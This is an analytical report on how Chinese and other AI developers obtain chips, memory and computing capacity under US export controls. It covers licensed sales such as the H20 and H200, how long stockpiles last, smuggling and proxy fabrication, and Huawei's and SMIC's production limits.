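# Backup supply routes for AI chips, cloud computing, data and staff under sanctions and export controls

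## What can be cut off, and what counts as a second route?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. States have long used such rules for weapons and for goods with both civil and military uses. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, applied them to the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to slow China's progress. Chinese developers kept working with chips they had bought before the rules took effect, Chinese-made chips, American chips they rented in Malaysia, and smuggled chips.

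China is the largest case, but others are exposed too. American developers depend on factories in Taiwan and minerals from China, and businesses in dozens of countries rely on American models that the US government could withdraw. A supply route is one way of getting an input. The damage from a cutoff depends on how many other routes the target has and whether they are really separate, which is harder to judge than it looks.

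### The inputs and their suppliers

A developer needs chips of its own or cloud capacity, meaning chips in somebody else's data centre. It also needs training data and staff who know how to train models. A company that builds products on another firm's model needs continued access to that model.

Chips have the fewest suppliers. In the last quarter of 2025, three American designers accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the world cloud market, and any of them can close a customer's account in a day. Data is less concentrated because anyone can collect public web text, though a few contractors supply much of the expert-written training material. Staff who have trained a very large model work at a few companies,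 most of them in the United States and China. A handful of American companies sell access to the strongest finished models, and in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons why governments target chips first. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, is detectable because a large training run needs a building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable because anyone with the specifications can count operations. By contrast, a dataset or a trained model is a file, which costs almost nothing to copy.

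China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

### From a design to a working data centre

Nvidia does not own a chip factory. Its engineers design a processor with specialised software, most of it American, and send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips under contract. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's and AMD's best chips. It depends on machines from a few toolmakers. American Action Forum names five: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

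The foundry produces dies, single pieces of processed silicon. A die can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. A packaging company, often TSMC again, then joins the dies and the HBM into one finished chip.

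Foundries and packagers handle every chip before it reaches a buyer, so they are well placed to catch an order placed through a front company. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for both.

Server makers mount the finished chips, commonly eight to a server or 72 to a rack, and a data centre adds power, cooling and networking. These steps run in series, so a gap at any one of them stops the process. A country with plenty of dies cannot turn them into AI chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it cannot train models on the finished chips without electricity.

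### How American controls work

An exporter has to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Advanced AI chips have their own entry on the control list. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), they needed a licence for export to about 40 countries, and to any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under the headquarters test, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

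A company that needs an export licence may not get one, and its chances depend partly on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no fixed answer in mind, but may still refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China. Officials expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, because firms seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

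The Entity List restricts exports to named companies, so it can block even ordinary goods. BIS lists a company when it has reason to believe that the company acts, or may well act, against American national security or foreign policy. An exporter then needs a licence whenever the company is a party to the deal, whether as buyer, intermediary or end user. BIS most often reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial.

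US export controls can also block goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over items made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if the maker used certain kinds of American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the logic. For example, between 2020 and 2024 the German company Bosch sold about $72 million of foreign-made automotive software and sensors, of a kind used in phones and cars, to the Chinese electronics company Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for these sales, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

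Sanctions target a person or country, whatever the goods. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American list, and Americans generally may not have any dealings with anyone on it, including sales, payments and loans. OFAC's restrictions also apply automatically to any company that listed persons own by half or more. BIS issued a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but has suspended it through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) ties the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

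China also has an export control list. In April 2025 it added 16 American entities and barred sales of dual-use goods to them. It has since suspended those measures, most recently for two months from November 10, 2026, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported.

The American chip rules have changed direction several times. The first limits on advanced chips and the tools for making them came in October 2022. In October 2023 BIS extended the limits to the slightly weakened chips Nvidia had designed to fit under them, and added the headquarters test. In December 2024 it brought HBM and more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under control. Sales of the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip made for China, stopped in April 2025. The licensed path for the H200 opened in January 2026, and in November 2026 BIS moved against the renting of chips abroad.

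### Five kinds of route

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every AI chip that Chinese developers can use and grouped the chips by origin: bought legally from abroad, smuggled, made in China, or located in another country and used remotely. By its central estimates, each origin supplied less than half of the total. A slightly different grouping with five categories also fits data, staff and models.

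- **Reserves.** The user buys ahead and lives off the stock. A stock of chips behaves unlike a stock of oil, since running a chip for a day hardly uses it up. It lasts for years and loses ground mainly because rivals keep buying better ones.
- **Second suppliers.** Another company lawfully sells something close enough, such as an AMD chip in place of an Nvidia one, or one firm's model in place of another's.
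- **Home production.** The country makes its own, as Huawei does with its Ascend chips.
- **Capacity located abroad.** The user leaves the chips in another country and reaches them over a network (remote access), or puts a research office where the staff are.
- **Illegal supply.** The best-known form is diversion, in which a permitted buyer sends the goods on to a forbidden one. Another is proxy fabrication, in which a front company orders chips from a foreign foundry on behalf of a sanctioned designer.

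The legal status of a supply route can change even if the chips stay where they are. In October 2026, large Chinese customers appeared to be renting Nvidia servers in Malaysia legally, but the companies renting out those servers now need an American licence to continue.

### When two routes are really one

Suppose a Chinese cloud company splits its orders between Nvidia and AMD to reduce its reliance on Nvidia. This protects it if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but not if production stops at TSMC, which makes both companies' chips, or if BIS restricts both. The BIS rule of January 2026 applies the same limits to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event closes several routes at once because they share a supplier, a country or a law.

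Whether two routes are independent therefore depends on the event. The table applies this to a large Chinese developer under three possible shocks. It is a rough estimate based on the supply chain described above, and it leaves out how quickly each effect would arrive.

| Route | Washington refuses every licence | Taiwan's foundries stop | Foreign toolmakers stop supplying China |
|---|---|---|---|
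| Reserve of Nvidia chips | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |
| AMD in place of Nvidia | Closes | Closes | No effect |
| Huawei chips made in China | Stays open | Stays open | Shrinks as machines wear out |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Closes for large customers | Lasts, without new chips | No effect |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Stays open, at a higher price | Dries up as stocks sell out | No effect |

Only the reserve remains available under all three, but it doesn't grow. Home production is the only route that can keep growing under the first two, which partly explains why Beijing spends so heavily on it even while the chips are worse.

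The law is the easiest shared part to overlook because it appears on no parts list. Even if a buyer uses a chip designer in Europe and a foundry in South Korea, the foreign direct product rule may well give BIS authority over the chips, because every advanced foundry uses American tools.

A single rule can also restrict routes that look quite different. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways for a Chinese company to get advanced computing power that it could not lawfully buy: renting it, having chips diverted through a third country, and having its own designs made at a foreign foundry. The November 2026 rule tightened restrictions on all three. A company that had spread its needs evenly across these routes would have had trouble with all of them a week later.

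### Measuring computing power

Comparing routes requires a common unit, and three are in use. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different levels of precision roughly comparable.

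Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP. The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP on the capacity that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so providing 758 of them would exceed the limit.

Researchers mostly prefer to count AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The H100 is the baseline because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Some newer figures use B300-equivalents, which are based on Nvidia's faster B300 instead.

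The conversion between B300-equivalents and H100-equivalents (H100e) depends on the bit length used to compare the chips. National Law Review puts the B300 at about 54,000 TPP, or 3.4 times the H100. That score is based on the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia sped up without doing the same for 8-bit work. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. A million B300-equivalents could therefore mean either 2.3 million or 3.4 million H100e. Epoch AI notes that the choice of bit length usually makes little difference, but here the 4-bit figure is almost 50% higher.

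All three units measure theoretical arithmetic speed, which is most misleading for chips such as the H20. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only some 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. Yet the H20 has more memory than the original H100, and its memory is faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a model to produce answers, which is called inference, because the model generates text one small piece at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably the better of the two chips for inference.

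The gap also appears in world totals. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. H100e is a fair guide to how large a model a country could train, but it can be far off as a measure of how many users the country could serve. For China, it probably underestimates that number because the country has so many H20s.

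## How far do licensed purchases and stockpiles carry a developer?

China has so many H20s because Nvidia designed the chip to fall just within American export limits, as it had done with two earlier chips. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with high interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its A100 and H100, kept their arithmetic speed about the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The slower interconnect mattered mainly to customers who wanted to train one model on thousands of chips.

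BIS restricted both chips a year later and set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then made the H20, which gave up most of that speed but kept very fast memory. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed.

### What the legal purchases add up to

In April 2026 ChinaTalk counted these sales by model, mostly from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Main sales period | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
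| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | October 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | October 2023 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, legal purchases made up about a sixth of the computing power available to Chinese developers and a little over 2 percent of the world's.

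After October 2022, Chinese companies had a reason to buy chips before they needed them, because a chip that was legal one year might be banned the next. Their purchases rose from about 31,000 H100e a year in the A100 period to about 155,000 in the year of the A800 and H800. Some of the increase was probably advance buying. But demand for AI chips also jumped everywhere after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the sales figures don't show how much of the increase came from each cause.

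The 2023 rule did not reduce the computing power that China bought legally each year. The H20 was far slower than the H800, but customers bought more than four times as many chips, so legal purchases held at roughly 160,000 H100 equivalents a year. The rule may still have prevented a large increase, since world demand was growing fast.

### The H20 and its successors

In April 2025 the White House announced that it would restrict Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips. It reversed the decision in July, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*, and Nvidia hoped to start deliveries soon. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways into the chip). State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs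 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that August, according to Fortune (2025). By November it had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licences, against a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library (2025). (The H20 ban also gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to turn to smugglers.)

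Beijing went further in September 2025, when it told TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Alibaba to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

A year later, these two companies and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a chip with similar performance, the RTX PRO 5500, for over $35 billion. They want this workstation card mainly for inference, and American rules still allow its sale. Nvidia may be able to fill very little of the order. One source told Reuters that partners might get 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, so the $35 billion probably overstates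 real demand. The likely shortfall also shows that advance buying only works if the supplier has chips to spare.

### The H200 licence and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the comparable MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory, which is also faster. Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to begin shipping in mid-February, starting with 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee*.

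Under the BIS rule of January 15, 2026, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well below both limits. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen whoever uses the chips, and the exporter has to list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

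Shipments of a product to China and Macau are also capped at half the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. This rules out chips like the H20, which has no American sales because Nvidia made it only for China. The cap also stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips, and the H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's latest (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

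Finally, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, and the testing has to take place in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice to reach a customer in Shenzhen. Nvidia can't easily avoid the detour, because BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped to China from any third country.

The detour also lets the US government collect its money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax the chips when they enter the country. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the proclamation Trump signed on January 14, puts a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. White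 & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that in practice the duty falls on chips not meant for use in the United States. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund importers can often claim on a duty when they re-export the goods.

The government's cut for the H200 is 25 percent. It is a duty on the value of the imported chips, so "25 percent of every sale", as many reports put it, is only roughly right. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, from November 2026, gives the cut as 15 percent of revenue, but that figure comes from an earlier arrangement for the H20. Trump confirmed in August 2025 that Nvidia would pay 15 percent, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Nvidia told investors the same month that officials expected this share of licensed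 H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it, according to VectorShift.

### Why so few H200s reached China

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, though later reports say 100,000. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data described in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Despite these approvals, Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s.

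The customers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted to reduce reliance on American technology and protect the market for Chinese chips. The chips passed through American territory so that Washington could collect its duty. According to Engadget, Beijing worried that they might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities as a result, which made it less willing to accept them. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

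The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of that size to those used to train the GPT-4 generation of models, but leading American labs now use systems of more than 100,000 chips. Chinese officials seem to have let the H200s in for training, where domestic chips do worst, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

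Regulators told buyers to keep most of the remaining chips in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take about 75,000 servers and 750 megawatts. The city's 47 data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, and a new cluster meant to ease the shortage will not open until 2029.

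An H200 counts as one H100e, so the chips in Hong Kong come to about 600,000 H100e, roughly 30 percent more than all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's count combined. If Beijing had let them in, the licensed route would have more than doubled.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips, a generation that includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October 25, about 2 percent of its revenue. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200 (Financial Express, 2026).

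The $2.4 billion sales figure also suggests that Nvidia had not sold most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. It works out to $4,000 per chip, and even the much weaker RTX PRO 5500 costs about $11,400. In August Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If most of the Hong Kong stock still belongs to Nvidia or its distributors, the halt may keep it there even if Beijing changes its position.

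Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who had lobbied for the H200 licence, had resigned as chief executive on November 12. The board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump intervened, but that does not seem to have restarted the shipments. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* described tighter American rules and more political pressure on both sides. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee for December 3, Huang said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). News coverage that day still described the sales as stopped.

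The US and Chinese governments have each blocked licensed chip sales at least once while the other allowed them. Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, when Chinese companies were still buying it, and Beijing held back imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them. A developer that relies on licensed imports therefore needs approval from both governments and a willing seller.

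The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out two positions on whether to sell at all. Huang argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push them to build their own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, replies that China is determined to build its own chips either way and that sales only help it in the meantime. The H200 episode supports Amodei on one point, since Beijing turned down most of the chips to avoid dependence. But Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's products, and they might well have become dependent if their government had let them buy more.

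### How long a stockpile lasts

A developer that loses the licensed route keeps the chips it already has. Some will fail each year, but that is usually the smaller problem. Stocks of parts, such as HBM and dies made by TSMC, shrink as chipmakers use them.

ChinaTalk's count does not deduct chips that have burnt out. If 5 percent failed each year from the middle of each sales period, and the owner could not replace them, about 407,000 of the 463,000 H100e would still have been working in April 2026. That 12 percent loss is smaller than the uncertainty in the count. At the same rate, half of a stockpile would still work after 13 years. The 5 percent rate is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on how hard the owner runs the chips and whether spare parts are available.

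Growing demand matters much more. Say a developer holds *k* times as many chips as it needs today, its needs multiply by *g* each year, and a fraction *f* of the chips fail. The stock is enough until

k × (1 − f)^t = g^t, which gives t = ln k / (ln g − ln(1 − f)).

If a developer's needs double every year (*g* = 2) and 5 percent of its chips fail annually, a stockpile of twice as many chips as it needs runs short after about 11 months. Each further doubling adds only another 11 months, so four times as many chips last 22 months and ten times as many last about three years. Raising the failure rate to 10 percent hardly changes these figures. Slower growth matters more: if needs grew by 25 percent a year, a double stock would last two and a half years. A company can therefore live off its stock for a long time if it only wants to keep an existing service running, but not if it is trying to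 keep up with the leading labs.

The table shows what happens to a stock of 100,000 chips that at first exactly meets the developer's needs and matches a rival's capacity. The rival's capacity then grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for 8-bit capacity.

| Years after cutoff | Chips still working | Share of own needs met | Size relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
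| 1 | 95,000 | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 90,250 | 23% | 13% |
| 3 | 85,700 | 11% | 5% |

Better software would slow the decline in the third column, because the developer could do more with each chip. It would help with the fourth column only if the rival lacked the same software.

Chips in storage also become a smaller share of world capacity. At the same 2.6-fold rate, six months in a Hong Kong warehouse would cut the H200s' share by 38 percent, even if none of them failed. But by the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan.

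## How far can home-made chips replace imported ones?

A Chinese company that can't pay such prices can turn to Huawei. In December 2026, Inc. Russia put the price of Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, at just over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Each H200 in a server sold on the mainland works out to about 750,000 yuan, including a share of the cost of the server's other parts.

Huawei's AI chips are hard to get. In September Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. An older model, the Ascend 910C, had sold out by late August, according to Liang (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. The AI lab DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner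 Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Many dies, few chips

Huawei designs its chips and sends most of the designs to SMIC, China's largest foundry. A finished Ascend 910C, the main model of 2025, contains two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Packaging ruins some of them. If 70 percent survive, then

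finished chips = 0.7 × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8).

If Huawei has 9.4 million dies, it has enough for about 3.3 million chips. But seven million HBM stacks are enough for only about 600,000 chips, and two million stacks for 175,000. With seven million stacks, Huawei would use 1.75 million dies and leave more than 7 million in storage.

These inputs are plausible. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no limit. But it expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, which it estimated would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 finished chips. That estimate leaves almost nothing for packaging losses. The study also noted that in that year's trade talks Beijing asked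 Washington to loosen the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to the machines that print chips.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. Many of its dies came from proxy fabrication, in which a front company places the order with the foundry. The foundry identifies its customer by the name on the order and the chip design, and the front company can supply a name that raises no suspicion. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC this way, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million and names Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, as the front. If both figures are right, each die cost about $170. The source became known later, when a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside.

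According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so if 70 percent of dies ended up in working chips, the 910Cs alone would have required about 1.9 million dies. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's supply of TSMC-made dies to run out by mid-2026.

The practice may have continued after that order. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that shell companies were still getting TSMC to make Huawei's network switches and its data-centre processor, which would free SMIC's production lines for Ascend chips. Feith (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute, warned in Senate testimony in June 2026, titled *AI and the American Dream*, that a gap in American rules might still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. BIS tightened those rules in November.

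### The memory stockpile

Samsung had failed to win large HBM orders from Western chip designers, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory to Huawei. The press had reported for months that export controls were coming. BIS announced them on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. It supplied 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million stacks in China's stock.

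Epoch AI estimated how much of this stock was left at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei received 80 percent of it and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging.

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stock, end of 2024 | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
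| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining memory stock is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stock in 2025, and it expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026. Huawei can't save the stock for better chips such as the 950DT, because it consists of older 16-gigabyte stacks and each of the 950DT's four slots needs a faster stack of at least 24 gigabytes.

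### Chinese memory

To make HBM, a factory stacks thin memory dies and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack, so small differences in quality compound with each layer. If each of eight layers had a 95 percent chance of success, 66 percent of stacks would work. At 85 percent per layer, only 27 percent would.

CXMT's results for HBM3E, the memory used in Nvidia's H200 and B300, are close to the lower figure. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E output is usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. CXMT therefore needs nearly three times as many wafers to make the same number of good stacks. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of the year anyway, because Chinese chip designers were short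 of memory.

CXMT has plenty of wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Epoch AI put the amount used for HBM at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But CXMT earned a gross margin of about 85 percent on its main business, ordinary memory, in the first half of 2026. Moving wafers to HBM at today's yields probably costs it money, so the switch may depend on pressure or subsidies from Beijing.

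Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, will supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. That may be too high, since Tom's Hardware found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and it could not confirm any output from XMC's line.

Huawei now designs its own memory but has not said who makes it. The 950DT uses one type, and its sister chip, the 950PR, uses a slower one. Huawei calls both HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the slower one is a relative of LPDDR, the cheap memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM.

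In February 2027 Huawei's researchers will present a more ambitious HBM design at a conference in San Francisco. It has twice as many data pins as the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows whether Huawei can make the memory economically, as UA.News notes in *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*. The shortage comes from limited production rather than a lack of designs.

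Huawei does not seem to expect Chinese memory to be enough. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules. A Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, four stacks for a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40 percent of what Huawei charges for the whole chip.

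The shortage has pushed up prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised theirs by 20 to 50 percent, according to The Standard. The Straits Times reported a 60 percent rise for the 950DT.

### Could SMIC become the limit?

Liang and Li (2026) disagree that dies are plentiful. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, they argue that China's more immediate problem is SMIC's limited capacity for 7-nanometre-class chips, the most advanced it makes in quantity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and has to compete with Huawei for wafers. Huawei also needs wafers for its phone chips.

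Estimates of that capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to increase it five-fold over two years to 100,000, which implies that SMIC started from about 20,000.

Die size matters as much as the number of wafers. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to catch one, and the share of good dies falls exponentially with area. Suppose, as Epoch AI does for illustration, that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. For a die of area *A* the share is then

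0.7^(A ÷ 137).

An estimated 18 percent of the 910C's dies work, compared with 35 percent of the Ascend 950's. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres and the 950's about 400. Because more of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, the number of working dies per wafer rises from about 19 to 62, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 62 good dies per wafer, making them would take fewer than 4,000 wafers a month, even with a fifth lost in packaging. That is less than a fifth of the lowest capacity estimate, so on these assumptions memory limits output more than wafer capacity does.

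SMIC's real yields may be much worse. Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That would be enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips, about half of what Epoch AI expects. The 950PR does without HBM but still needs two dies from SMIC, so the problem shifts to die supply. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

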